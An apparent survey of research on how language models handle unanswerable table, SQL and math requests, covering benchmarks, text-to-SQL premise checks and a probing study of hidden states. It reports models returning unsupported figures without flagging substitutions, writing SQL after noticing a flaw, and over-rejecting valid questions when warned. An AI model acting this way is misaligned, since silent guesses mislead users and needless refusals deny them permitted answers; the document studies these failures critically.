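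The result can be checked against a second case that used the same workbook. In that case, the researchers kept the total scores but gave one of the dimension columns the same header as the totals. One of the two columns yields a mean of 3.93 and 58.48% high performers, and the other yields 3.96 and 69.79%. Whichever column holds the real totals, the share of high performers Gemini reported was less than a third of the true share.

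GPT-5.5, which worked on this second version, counted 399 rows in which the two columns disagreed. It then chose "Total Score" over "Total Score.1", although both columns had the same header in the file and pandas had added the suffix when loading it. GPT-5.5 reported 3.93 and 58.48% without mentioning the other column.

When asked how many people appeared in both of two lists, with the file for one list missing, Qwen3.6 27B noted that the list was absent but still answered "0". The answer had been 30 when both lists were available. Zero can be the right answer to such a question, so a user is even less likely to spot this error than to doubt a mean of 3.16.

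### Small tables and a warning

*TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models that are now several generations old, so its figures do not describe current models. It took word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and moved the numbers into a table. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay x eggs a day. She eats y, bakes with z and sells the rest for w dollars each. The values are in Janet's row, among rows for about twenty invented people.

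In a subset called "Imperfect", half of the flawed tables lack a value that the problem needs. In the problem about Janet's eggs, for example, the number she eats is replaced with null. The other half contain a contradiction. Janet's 16 eggs, less 3 eaten and 4 used for baking, leave 9 to sell, but an extra column gives 12. The paper's main text lists 500 tables of each kind, while its appendix lists 250 of each plus 500 sound problems. The appendix's counts are consistent with the paper's overall averages.

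Tian and colleagues told the models that a table might have omissions, and defined the score as the share of flawed problems that a model rejected. In one passage, they interpret high scores as a sign that models answer too readily, which contradicts this definition. Their other remarks fit the definition, including one that some small models do well only because they reject most problems. The table below uses the definition and shows results for tables in Markdown, a plain-text format.

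| Model | Missing value: rejected | Contradiction: rejected | Sound problems solved without the warning | Sound problems solved with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 82.8% | 68.0% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 21.1% | 78.4% | 64.3% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 65.6% | 27.6% | 81.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.0% | 6.8% | 64.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.2% | 69.6% | 24.0% | 6.2% |

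Rejections alone prove little. In the bottom row, Qwen2.5 3B rejected about as many flawed problems as DeepSeek v3, but once warned, it solved only 6% of the sound ones.

The last two columns suggest how much the warning lowered scores on sound problems. DeepSeek v3 scored 19 percentage points lower with the warning, and GPT-4 scored 14 points lower. The comparison is approximate, because the set without the warning had 797 problems and the set with it had 500 of similar difficulty. The figures also don't separate losses due to false rejections from those due to faulty arithmetic. Tian and colleagues write that every model got worse, but their detailed results show slight improvements for a few weak models.

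DeepSeek v3 made one of its errors by treating a null as zero. In the problem, a singer called Elaina makes her final concert twice as long as her usual ones and then performs an encore. The table gives the whole evening as 65 minutes and the encore as null. DeepSeek v3 took the null to mean 0 minutes, "since no encore is performed", and concluded that a usual concert lasts 32.5 minutes. If the encore had lasted 15 minutes, the answer would have been 25 minutes. In Codd's terms, the model treated a missing but applicable value as inapplicable, even though the problem includes an encore.

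Qwen-Math 7B handled a similar gap differently. It wrote that the table didn't give the price of a customer's bagel, then proposed using the average of what the other customers had paid. That average doesn't answer what this customer owed, though it might be acceptable as a labelled estimate in a sales forecast.

### Why the two tests disagree

DeepSeek v3 rejected 83% of the problems with a missing value in 2025, while GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, averaged 24% on a different test in 2026. The tests differ in at least three ways that would favour the older models, so the lower figure does not mean that models have become worse at this.

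The warning probably matters most. TabularMath and TrustDABench both test tables in which two columns share a header but hold different values. After a warning, Qwen3 14B, a small model, rejected 21% of these in TabularMath, while no model scored above 2.16% on this kind of conflict in TrustDABench. Shi and colleagues report that prompts alerting a model to such changes raise its score significantly, especially for stronger models, but that reliability remains low. They give no figures, so the size of the effect on their tasks is unknown.

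The tasks also differ in length. A TabularMath problem needs one row and a few sums, and the prompt contains the table, including the word "null". The tables in TrustDABench average well over a thousand rows, and the model analyzes them with code. Because pandas skips blanks when it computes a mean, the model may never encounter the gap it should report.

Finally, Shi and colleagues require the right reason for a full score in TrustDABench, whereas Tian and colleagues report the share of TabularMath problems that a model rejects. A model that rejects nearly everything can do well on the flawed half of TabularMath, as Qwen2.5 3B did, but would earn little in TrustDABench unless it also identified what was missing. The two tests differ in all three ways at once, and the published results don't show how much each difference contributes.

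### Tables with a hidden cell

In an earlier experiment, *TUBench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models pictures of tables with multiple-choice questions. They paired each of 200 answerable questions with an unanswerable version, made by covering a cell that the answer depends on. In one pair, the question is whether the left or the center midfielder took more shots, and the altered picture hides how many shots the center midfielder missed.

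He and colleagues report accuracy along with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Together the two scores imply these counts:

| Model | Unanswerable questions recognized (of 200) | Answerable questions rejected (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 117 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 0 |

The best of these models, all long since superseded, treated about four in ten unanswerable questions as answerable, and they almost never treated an answerable question as unanswerable. Because the models could pick from listed options, the experiment is better evidence of how readily they answer than of whether they would invent a figure.

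Only the unanswerable pictures had a covered cell, so models could have treated any covered cell as a sign that the question was unanswerable. To test this, He and colleagues also covered cells that had nothing to do with the question. Models did about as well on those pictures as on the originals, so they weren't simply rejecting every table with a covered cell.

### Is it wrong to leave out a row?

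Some of the failures in TrustDABench are open to dispute. In one, a table lists 21 suppliers, and the question asks for the average number of transactions and the average amount. Shi and colleagues blanked the amount for one supplier. Gemini averaged the counts over 21 suppliers and the amounts over 20, and reported an average amount of $311,100. The researchers count this as a failure because the model changed the denominator without saying so, but SQL's AVG function also leaves missing values out of the denominator. If the deleted amount was $30,000, as the file suggests, the full average would have been about $297,700.

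Other researchers would accept the smaller denominator. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 53 tasks around tables with flaws such as blanks, placeholder values like 9999 and impossible entries, but made sure each table still had one correct answer. A model can sometimes work out the damaged value from other cells, such as a body mass index from height and weight. When it can't, the correct treatment in RADAR is to drop the row. *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) classes averages over partly available data as answerable but leaves such questions out of its experiment.

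A reply that gave $311,100 as the average of the 20 recorded amounts, and named the supplier with no recorded amount, would be true under any of these conventions. The dispute also concerns only blanked values, which account for 18% of the AIDABench-QA replies without a valid refusal, so most of the failures would remain even if graders excused all of those.

RADAR measures a related problem. Its tables do determine a number, so the test shows whether a model finds that number but doesn't measure refusals. Gu and colleagues told their models to look out for all five kinds of flaw. Using code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question on clean tables correctly, but its accuracy fell to 51% when values were missing and to 41% when entries contradicted one another, such as an end time earlier than a start time. GPT-4.1 fell from 98% to 38% and 30%. These models are also old, but the results show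 that a general warning doesn't ensure that a model handles a flaw correctly, and that accuracy on clean tables is a poor guide to accuracy on damaged ones.

### Newer models and strictly undefined requests

TrustDABench does not include the strongest models from a more recent test of workbooks, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026). *GDP.xlsx* collected 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields and graded the replies against detailed checklists. An attempt passes only if it meets every item. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 29.1%.

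In 14 of the 70 tasks, the model has to notice that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file can't answer part of it. One request asks which fields of a medical survey identify people who are housebound or have arthritis. The baseline form has no field for arthritis, and a complete reply must say so, but one attempt that Garre and colleagues examined did not. The overall pass rates also depend on finding data across sheets, applying business rules and many other skills, so Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 38.3% doesn't measure how often it returns an unsupported number. There is no result comparable to GPT-5.5's 24.21% for the three leaders, or for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Garre and colleagues also tested.

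There is even less evidence on requests that are undefined in the strict sense. A brief search of the literature found no test of how models handle zero denominators, empty selections or undefined statistics in tables, although one may exist. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases when they blank values, since their instructions say that a legitimate zero or an empty result is not missing data. Their definition of an answerable task does not account for these cases either. It requires a complete question, terms that match the data in only one way, and sufficient, consistent evidence. South's growth rate meets all these conditions, because the table records both quarters and nothing contradicts them, but the division has no result.

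## What happens when the question becomes a database query?

A sales table with three regions fits in a prompt, but a company database usually doesn't. OncoMX, a cancer biomarker database used in *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025), averages about 2.6 million rows per table. With databases this large, developers commonly give the model the schema and have it write an SQL query, which the database then runs. In this approach, called text-to-SQL, an unsupported number can arise without the model making up a figure, because the database will compute one from real records if the query runs.

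Suppose a database holds the example table under the name `sales`, with the columns `region`, `q1_revenue`, `q2_revenue` and `q2_orders`. When a user asks for North's growth, a typical system works like this:

1. A program puts the schema and the question into a prompt, sometimes with a few sample rows.
2. The model writes a query that computes `100.0 * (q2_revenue - q1_revenue) / q1_revenue` for North.
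3. The database checks the grammar of the query and the names of its columns, runs it and returns 25.
4. If the database reports an error instead, some systems send the message back to the model and ask for a corrected query.
5. The system displays the result, or a model turns it into a sentence such as "North grew 25%."

The model can write the query without reading the 0 in South's row, and the user may see the answer but not the query.

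### Four repairs that produce a figure

The table has no costs, so no query can compute North's profit margin. But a model that uses first-quarter revenue in place of cost can write a query that runs:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (q2_revenue - q1_revenue) / q2_revenue AS margin_pct
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'North';
```

The database returns 20 under the heading `margin_pct`, a name the model chose. The arithmetic is right, since (150 − 120) / 150 is 20%. But that is the rise in revenue as a share of second-quarter revenue, not a profit margin.

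South's growth needs a different repair, because the plain formula makes PostgreSQL stop with an error. Programmers often guard against this with two SQL functions. `NULLIF(q1_revenue, 0)` turns a zero divisor into NULL, which makes the whole quotient NULL, and `COALESCE` then replaces the NULL with a default:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(100.0 * (q2_revenue - q1_revenue)
                / NULLIF(q1_revenue, 0), 0) AS growth_pct
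FROM sales
WHERE region = 'South';
```

This returns 0, so a region whose revenue rose from nothing to $45,000 appears not to have grown. `NULLIF` alone is good practice, because it keeps a single zero from stopping a report on thousands of regions and leaves a NULL for somebody to notice. `COALESCE` replaces that NULL with 0. Without its last line, the query covers all three regions and returns 25, 0 and 0, because East's growth is also NULL and becomes 0. The average of that column is 8.3%, although the table determines a growth rate only for North.

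The other two repairs in this table take even less code.

| Request | Repair | Result | What the figure actually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's profit margin | Q1 revenue stands in for cost | 20% | The rise as a share of Q2 revenue |
| South's growth | A guard supplies a default | 0% | The default itself |
| East's growth | 0 replaces NULL | −100% | East's growth if it had sold nothing |
| Mean Q2 revenue of regions with over 500 orders | The query leaves out the filter | 97.5 | The mean of all recorded regions |

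### Why a successful run proves little

A database checks a query's grammar, names and data types, but it never receives the user's question, so it can't check whether the query matches that question. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched pair of questions that shows the consequence. The sound question asks how many tweets in a table date from a Wednesday, and the flawed one asks how many tweets are likely to appear next Wednesday, which the table can't settle. Llama 4 Maverick answered the flawed question by counting the rows marked "Wednesday", using exactly the same query that DeepSeek V3.2 wrote for the sound one. The query runs both times and returns the same number, which is correct for the sound question but unsupported for the flawed one.

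In terms of partial functions, a successful run shows only that the table is in the domain of the query the model wrote, which can be larger than the domain of the quantity the user requested. The guarded growth query agrees with the growth formula on every complete table where the formula has a value, and returns 0 on the other complete tables. It would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up only of answerable questions.

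An error is sometimes the only sign that a query has gone wrong, and a system that retries until the errors stop removes that sign. When Saxer and colleagues let Llama 3.3 70B correct a failed query up to three times on questions about OncoMX, the database errors disappeared, but the number of wrong results went up. All of these questions had answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about undefined requests. Still, when a model is told to correct a query that caused a division-by-zero error, an obvious fix is to add a guard that returns a default value.

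A query can also fail when the table does define the number. If the query looks for "north" in lower case, PostgreSQL finds no rows in a table that spells it "North", even though North's growth is 25%.

### Checking the question first

Because running the query settles so little, researchers have tried to catch bad questions before a query is written. Saxer and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic.

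*PHOTON* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that put a classifier in front of the query writer. The classifier marked the confusing words in a question, and the system then suggested a replacement or asked the user to rephrase. To train and test the classifier, Zeng and colleagues generated 5,330 untranslatable questions, some by deleting a word, so that "How many countries exist?" became "How many are there?"

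In *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024) mostly edited the database instead, reasoning that users often don't know what it contains. Removing a column or a cell value can leave an ordinary question without an answer. Models then sorted questions into nine classes, one answerable, four ambiguous and four unanswerable. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, got 77.4% right when the prompt included worked examples and exactly the relevant cell values.

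In both projects, the system checks the question as a separate, explicit task. A model that receives only a request for SQL has to make that check unprompted.

### PremiseSQL

Lin and colleagues tested whether models do. They took 1,800 sound questions from Spider and BIRD, two standard text-to-SQL collections, and paired each with a flawed version. There are nine kinds of flaw, with 200 pairs for each. For eight kinds, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question to introduce exactly one flaw. Gemini 2.5 Pro and human reviewers then rejected about 85% of the 15,192 candidates. For the ninth kind, Lin and colleagues kept the original question and withheld part of the schema it needs.

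Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The plain prompt supplies the schema and the question, asks for SQL, and lets the model return null with a reason. A second prompt adds that the question may contain errors and tells the model to assess its validity before answering. The third asserts that the question is flawed, which is false for half of the questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies to flawed questions, and closely matched human graders on a sample. The averages over the sixteen models were:

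| | Plain prompt | "May contain errors" | "Is flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions: model notices a flaw | 31.9% | 67.2% | 93.1% |
| Flawed questions: model identifies the right kind of flaw | 31.1% | 61.9% | 79.0% |
| Sound originals: model writes a query | 98.8% | 90.3% | 52.3% |
| Sound originals: model judges the question valid | not asked | 82.6% | 32.1% |

With the plain prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 41.7% and Llama 4 Maverick 14.7%.

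A model sometimes notices a flaw in a question and writes SQL anyway. When asked about next Wednesday's tweets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash explained that historical data can't determine the forecast, then wrote a query that counts past Wednesdays under the heading `likely_tweets`. A system that runs the query and displays only the result would show the user a number labelled as a forecast, but not the explanation, which is in a different field.

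The third prompt gets models to flag flawed questions, but they also reject many of the original, sound ones. Half of the questions are flawed, so a model that called every question invalid would be right 50% of the time. Under the third prompt, 59% of "invalid" verdicts were correct, compared with 80% under the second. With the third prompt, Qwen3.5-397B noticed 96.8% of the flaws but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the sound questions.

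Some of the fall in query writing may come from the wording, since the first two prompts tell the model to generate SQL, while the third tells it to explain the problem. But that difference can't easily account for the drop in validity judgments, with models calling only about a third of the sound questions valid.

A model can detect most flaws while rejecting few valid questions. Warned only that a question may contain errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 70.6% of the flaws and still classified 99.0% of the originals as valid. With the same warning, DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of the flaws but wrote queries for fewer than half of the originals.

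These percentages don't measure how often models give unsupported numbers, because many of the questions ask for names or lists, and flawed questions are graded on whether the model wrote SQL, regardless of what the SQL would return.

### Which flaws resemble an undefined request?

Detection depended heavily on the kind of flaw. These figures are averages over the sixteen models with the prompt that warns of possible errors:

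| Flaw | Example | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The question contradicts itself | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97% |
| The question contradicts the schema | An actor's email address, when no column holds one | 92% |
| SQL can't express it | Genres in which directors will improve over five years | 90% |
| It needs outside knowledge | Oscar nominations, when the database has none | 86% |
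| A concept has no agreed measure | The number of "impactful reviews" | 76% |
| A condition is missing | Coin prices on "that day", with no day given | 61% |
| Part of the schema is withheld | A character's powers, with nothing linking the two | 59% |
| The wording is ambiguous | "Highest sales", in orders, units or revenue | 24% |
| The intent is unclear | "The situation with their followers" | 19% |

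Self-contradictory questions come closest to an undefined request in the strict sense. The mean revenue of films released both in 1945 and after 2000 would be 0/0 in any table that gives each film one release date. But a question about which episode both won and lost an award has a truthful answer, "none". The graders failed GPT-6.1 Sol for writing a query that searches for such an episode, although the query should return an empty list on consistent data. A model can also find the contradiction in the wording of the question, but it would have to look at the data to find South's zero. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice that South has no growth rate.

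North's profit margin resembles two rows of the table, the contradiction with the schema and the withheld schema. In both, something the query needs is missing, but models noticed 92% of the contradictions and only 59% of the withheld schemas. The difference probably comes from how Lin and colleagues built them. To contradict the schema, GPT-5.1 rewrote the question to ask for something the database doesn't cover, such as an actor's email address. When the schema is withheld, the database was meant to answer the question, so the remaining columns are likely to include plausible substitutes. These items also skipped the review that filtered the other eight kinds, so a few may still have been answerable another way. A company table that happens to lack a cost column is more like the withheld schema, so 59% is probably the better guide to it.

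### How models make a flawed question runnable

Lin and colleagues also examined 8,000 replies in which a model had missed or misidentified the flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 checked each reply for four mechanisms, and a mechanism counted only if both found it. The examples below apply the definitions to the sales table.

| Mechanism | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption injection: the model adds a value, meaning or substitute that nothing supports | 72.6% | Q1 revenue stands in for cost |
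| Misuse of context: the model draws a false conclusion from the schema or sample rows | 10.8% | No West region in three sample rows, so the company has none |
| Contradiction reinterpretation: the model changes how incompatible conditions combine | 1.4% | "Over 500 orders and under 100" becomes "over 500 or under 100" |
| Constraint omission: the model leaves out an explicit condition | 0.9% | The filter for 500 orders disappears |

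The two judges did not agree on any mechanism in about 16% of the failures. Lin and colleagues left questions with a withheld schema out of the sample because they could no longer reconstruct what the models had been given.

Assumption injection would probably include using a similar column, replacing a NULL with zero and supplying a default for a zero divisor, since each adds something to the query that neither the user nor the table provided. Dropping a filter would count as constraint omission. The figure for omission is low partly because the definition is strict and doesn't cover vague words such as "serious".

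One of the benchmark's questions asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The database stores a description of each allergy but not its severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the descriptions that contain "serious" or "severe", so a patient with a life-threatening peanut allergy recorded as "peanut allergy" would get a count of zero. GPT-5.4 counted all of the patient's allergies, though its explanation mentioned that the severity was missing. ChatGLM-5.1 replied that the number can't be determined and wrote no SQL.

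Assumption injection accounted for 81% of the sampled failures under the plain prompt and 31% under the prompt that asserts a flaw, while misuse of context rose from 1.5% to 58%. These are shares of the remaining failures, so they show a change in the kind of error, not that misuse of context became common overall. Misuse of context usually leads a model to reject a question for the wrong reason, so the user gets an incorrect explanation rather than an invented figure.

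The same mistake can stop a model from answering a valid question. Asked when Rome ("Roma" in the database) hosted the Olympics, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote no query because the city didn't appear in the rows it had been given. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro also noticed that the city was missing from those rows, but wrote the query anyway. That was the better choice, because a few sample rows can't show that a value is missing from the whole table.

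### What the schema can't show

In *Query Carefully*, Saxer and colleagues assembled 80 unanswerable questions about the OncoMX database, ten in each of eight categories, and put them to Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt contained only rules for when to reply "unanswerable question", the model identified a little over a third of them. Adding up to five answerable and five unanswerable examples raised this to nearly 80%, with no loss of accuracy on a separate set of 99 answerable questions.

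The gains varied by category. With both kinds of example, the model recognized almost every question that needs a missing column, such as one about the 3D structure of a protein. It recognized only half of the questions that depend on a missing value, and at most 30% of those in which two or more columns fit. Each category has only ten questions. The unanswerable examples came from the same 80 questions used for testing, with only the question under test removed, which probably helped the model.

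A schema can show that a column is missing but not that a value is, because it lists only the columns. One of the missing-value questions asks for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", and the schema doesn't rule out such tissues. The query would return an empty list, which is a fair answer to this question. For a mean over the same tissues, the database would return NULL, and the system could then report that no samples matched, much as CO-OP did in 1978. But the model in this pipeline had to decide before the query ran.

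People have the same difficulty. In *PRACTIQ*, Dong and colleagues showed SQL experts each question with its schema and some retrieved cell values. The experts often classed questions about a missing value as answerable, mostly because they assumed the value existed and the retrieval had failed to find it.

As with the missing values, a model given only the schema cannot detect the problem with South's growth. The schema and the correct formula are the same for North and South, but the division fails for South.

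### Unanswerable questions in conversation

Some systems can talk to the user before settling on a query. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this setting, nine with downloadable weights plus Claude Haiku 5.5. They prompted each model to reply with SQL if a question was answerable, a clarifying question if it was ambiguous, and an explanation if it was unanswerable. Relying on their own classification of each question, the models gave an acceptable explanation for unanswerable questions 82% of the time on BIRD databases and 84% on Spider databases.

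That is far above the 32% detection rate under the plain prompt in *PremiseSQL*. The most likely reason is that the prompt in *ABISS* explicitly gives models the option of explaining why there is no answer, although the questions, models and grading also differ. The unanswerable questions in *ABISS* need something absent from the schema, need outside knowledge or have nothing to do with the database. Models in *PremiseSQL* also found most flaws of this kind fairly easy to notice. Ambiguity was again harder to detect, and the models classed about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable.

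Asking the user to clarify a question may not make it answerable. In *CLARITY*, which describes an Oracle framework for generating text-to-SQL tests, Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for assuming that a question has a single source of ambiguity and that the user will resolve it. A question can easily have two problems at once. "How did North do on profit?" might mean the amount or the margin, and if the user replies "the margin", the wording is clear, but the table still lacks the costs needed to calculate it.

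Sullutrone and colleagues also define an unanswerable question formally. For a question q, a database D and any supplied background knowledge K, f(q, D, K) is the set of valid SQL queries that correctly answer q. The question is ambiguous if the set contains at least two queries that are not equivalent, and unanswerable if the set is empty. North's margin is unanswerable under this definition because no query computes it.

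It is less clear whether the question about South's growth is answerable. The unguarded division expresses the request exactly, so if a correct translation is enough, the set is not empty and the question counts as answerable. A model that writes that division has then done what was required, and whatever handles the error or the NULL has to tell the user that no growth rate exists. If a correct answer has to be a value, the set is empty, because no query can return South's growth rate.

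## Does a model register that no value exists?

A model that reports 45% growth for South may have missed the zero in the table, or the zero may have affected its internal computation and the model produced a percentage anyway. The user sees the same reply either way, but in the first case the model needs to get better at detecting the problem, and in the second it needs to act on what it detected.

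Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematics and code, because the rules of arithmetic or of a programming language settle whether an answer exists.

### Word problems with something wrong

Early tests measured only models' replies. In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) altered school word problems to build a set of 5,200 questions, half unanswerable. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 85%, against 93% for human volunteers on a sample. About four fifths of the unanswerable questions omit a necessary fact or state it vaguely, so few are undefined in the strict sense. One that comes close is how many triangles with a height and width of 0 inches fit inside a 2-inch square, since dividing the areas gives 4/0.

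*Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether models could spot a flaw when asked about it directly. GPT-3.5 recognized 93% of short statements that rested on a false assumption, but it flagged only 33% of flawed problems when it had to solve whole problems. Telling it to assess each problem before calculating raised this to 88%, although the F1 score implies that it then also flagged nearly half of the sound problems.

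*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) expands the same group's earlier test to 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with its sound original. In one, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives $700 to a daughter. He has only $500 left before the gift, so the calculation gives −$200. Models received full marks for identifying the flaw and half marks for a vague or partial diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 0.61, DeepSeek-R1 0.82 and Grok-3-Reasoning 0.89, though all three models are now old.

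Weak mathematical ability explains little of this. GPT-4o scored 0.61 on the flawed problems, and 0.62 when Ma and colleagues counted only those whose originals it could solve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 89% of the originals but scored 0.27 on the flawed versions.

Many of these problems are not undefined requests, though. Zaid's subtraction has a result, which might be an overdraft. About 41% of the flawed problems contain inconsistent conditions, and *FlowEdit* (2026) points out that such a problem typically has several answers, one for each consistent set of conditions. It therefore resembles a pair of conflicting sales sheets more than South's growth rate. Later models also have this weakness. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of graduate-level and research-adjacent mathematics, includes 99 prompts that are invalid as written, and even strong proprietary models often try to answer them.

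A reply can also show that a model noticed the flaw and carried on. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each, and sorted the replies by hand into five categories:

- *Wrong*: the reply contains an ordinary mistake.
- *Solved*: the model calculates with the given numbers and doesn't mention a problem.
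- *Noticed*: the model mentions the problem but calculates anyway. GPT-4.1 found that Jill had −3 peaches, "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math".
- *Addressed*: the model changes the problem or adds a realistic assumption.
- *Declined*: the model states that no meaningful solution is possible.

The set includes 27 problems that make no sense, among them a classic from mathematics education: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders answered with a number. The language models declined about a third of the senseless problems, mostly ones like this, where the question has nothing to do with the figures. The share of "noticed" replies rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 16% for o3, and failure to notice can't explain those replies. But o3 also solved 29% of the senseless problems without comment, and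 those replies don't show whether the flaw registered.

### Finding a signal inside the model

To learn what a reply doesn't show, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers (a few thousand in most of the models discussed here) that later layers use. Du and Hu recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token in a middle layer, before the model had written anything.

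A *direction* in these states is a way all the numbers can change together. If the average state is (2, 5) for one group of prompts and (3, 9) for another, the direction from the first group to the second is (1, 4).

To find a direction for impossibility, the two researchers used 800 matched pairs from mathematics and 800 from Python. One of the impossible prompts is 84 ÷ 0. A suitable partner would be 84 ÷ 23, which asks for the same operation and has an answer, about 3.65. The code prompts include adding a number to a piece of text and asking for the eleventh item of a three-item list. The procedure has four steps:

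1. Divide the prompts into two halves, one for finding the direction and one for testing it.
2. In the first half, find the 100 directions along which the states of *answerable* prompts vary most, and remove these from every state. On Du and Hu's interpretation, they mainly reflect topic and wording.
3. Average what is left for the impossible prompts and for the answerable ones, and subtract. The difference is the recognition direction.
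4. Score each prompt in the second half by the cosine between what is left of its state and the recognition direction.

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.71. A procedure that extracts information from hidden states like this is called a probe. This probe is deliberately simple. It uses a single direction, so it can't learn a complicated rule of its own.

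AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Suppose two impossible prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two answerable ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The impossible prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

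Du and Hu tested 11 models with between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The mean AUC over both subjects was 0.939, and the lowest for any single model on one subject was 0.841. The signal does not depend on training a model to follow instructions, since six base models, which had only learned to continue text, reached a mean AUC of 0.977 on the mathematics prompts.

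### Impossibility or a telltale symbol?

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Almost any prompt that contains "÷ 0" is impossible, so a direction that merely tracked a zero after a division sign would score very well on those prompts. Results by category, which Du and Hu give for eight models, suggest that this is a serious concern:

| Impossible request | Example | AUC, lowest to highest model |
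|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.970 to 1.000 |
| Python name that nobody has defined | `undef + 1` | 0.966 to 1.000 |
| Trigonometric function where it has no value | tan(π/2) | 0.674 to 0.870 |
| Python method that the object lacks | `(5).append(1)` | 0.625 to 0.892 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.552 to 0.958 |

Unlike the first two examples, the matrix contains no obvious clue. Seeing that it has no inverse requires calculating 2 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 0. For such matrices, Mistral 7B's states separated the two groups barely better than chance. This pattern doesn't settle the matter, because obvious cases would also be easier for a model that really did represent impossibility. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.958 on the matrices, which would be hard to reach by simply detecting symbols.

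Du and Hu checked several other explanations. Impossible and answerable prompts have nearly the same length, and the recognition direction is much worse at separating hard questions from easy ones (AUC 0.61) than impossible from answerable ones (0.96). Neither check rules out that the direction detects telltale symbols, such as division signs. A more relevant test used the direction learned from mathematics to pick out questions with a false premise, such as why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen. These questions contain no division signs. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models, so the direction captures something broader than mathematical notation in some models but little beyond it in others.

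### Recognition, reports and refusals

Du and Hu suggest that models with this signal still answer because the signal doesn't feed into the part of the computation that produces a refusal. To test this, they built a second direction by subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They confirmed that this direction affects refusals in most of the models.

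They built a third direction from the models' behaviour. For four of the models, they compared impossible prompts where the reply acknowledged the problem, for instance by saying "undefined" or naming the Python error, with those where the model just answered. These requests are undefined in the strict sense, and the four models acknowledged the problem in 184 of 386 classified replies (48%). None of the replies met a strict standard for refusal, such as "I cannot answer".

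| Directions compared | Mean cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and safety refusal | 0.087 | About 85° |
| Recognition and acknowledging the problem | 0.40 | About 66° |
| Acknowledging the problem and safety refusal | 0.08 | About 85° |

The first row covers all 11 models. The other rows cover three because Du and Hu excluded the fourth model, whose labels were checked less, from those averages.

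The first row supports the distinction between reporting that a value doesn't exist and refusing a harmful request, but that distinction explains less of the failure than Du and Hu suggest. The right reply to 84 ÷ 0 is that it is undefined, and a model can say so without using its refusal mechanism, as these models did about half the time. A low cosine is also unsurprising, because two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular when states have thousands of numbers. The measured cosines were 2 to 13 times as large as those for random directions, so recognition and safety refusal are slightly related.

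The cosine of 0.40 is partial evidence against a pure routing explanation. Because it is positive, the prompts that a model flagged must lie farther along the recognition direction, on average, than the impossible prompts it answered. The signal therefore tended to be weaker where the model failed, so some wrong answers may come from weak recognition rather than from a clear signal that the model didn't use. The AUC of 0.939 can't separate these possibilities because it pools the impossible prompts that models handled well with those they didn't.

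### Changing the signal

A signal can be readable without affecting the reply. To test whether this one has an effect, Du and Hu altered it while four models were writing, a technique called steering. If the signal does affect the reply, adding the recognition direction to the hidden states should make a model call answerable questions invalid, and subtracting it should make the model answer impossible questions it had previously flagged.

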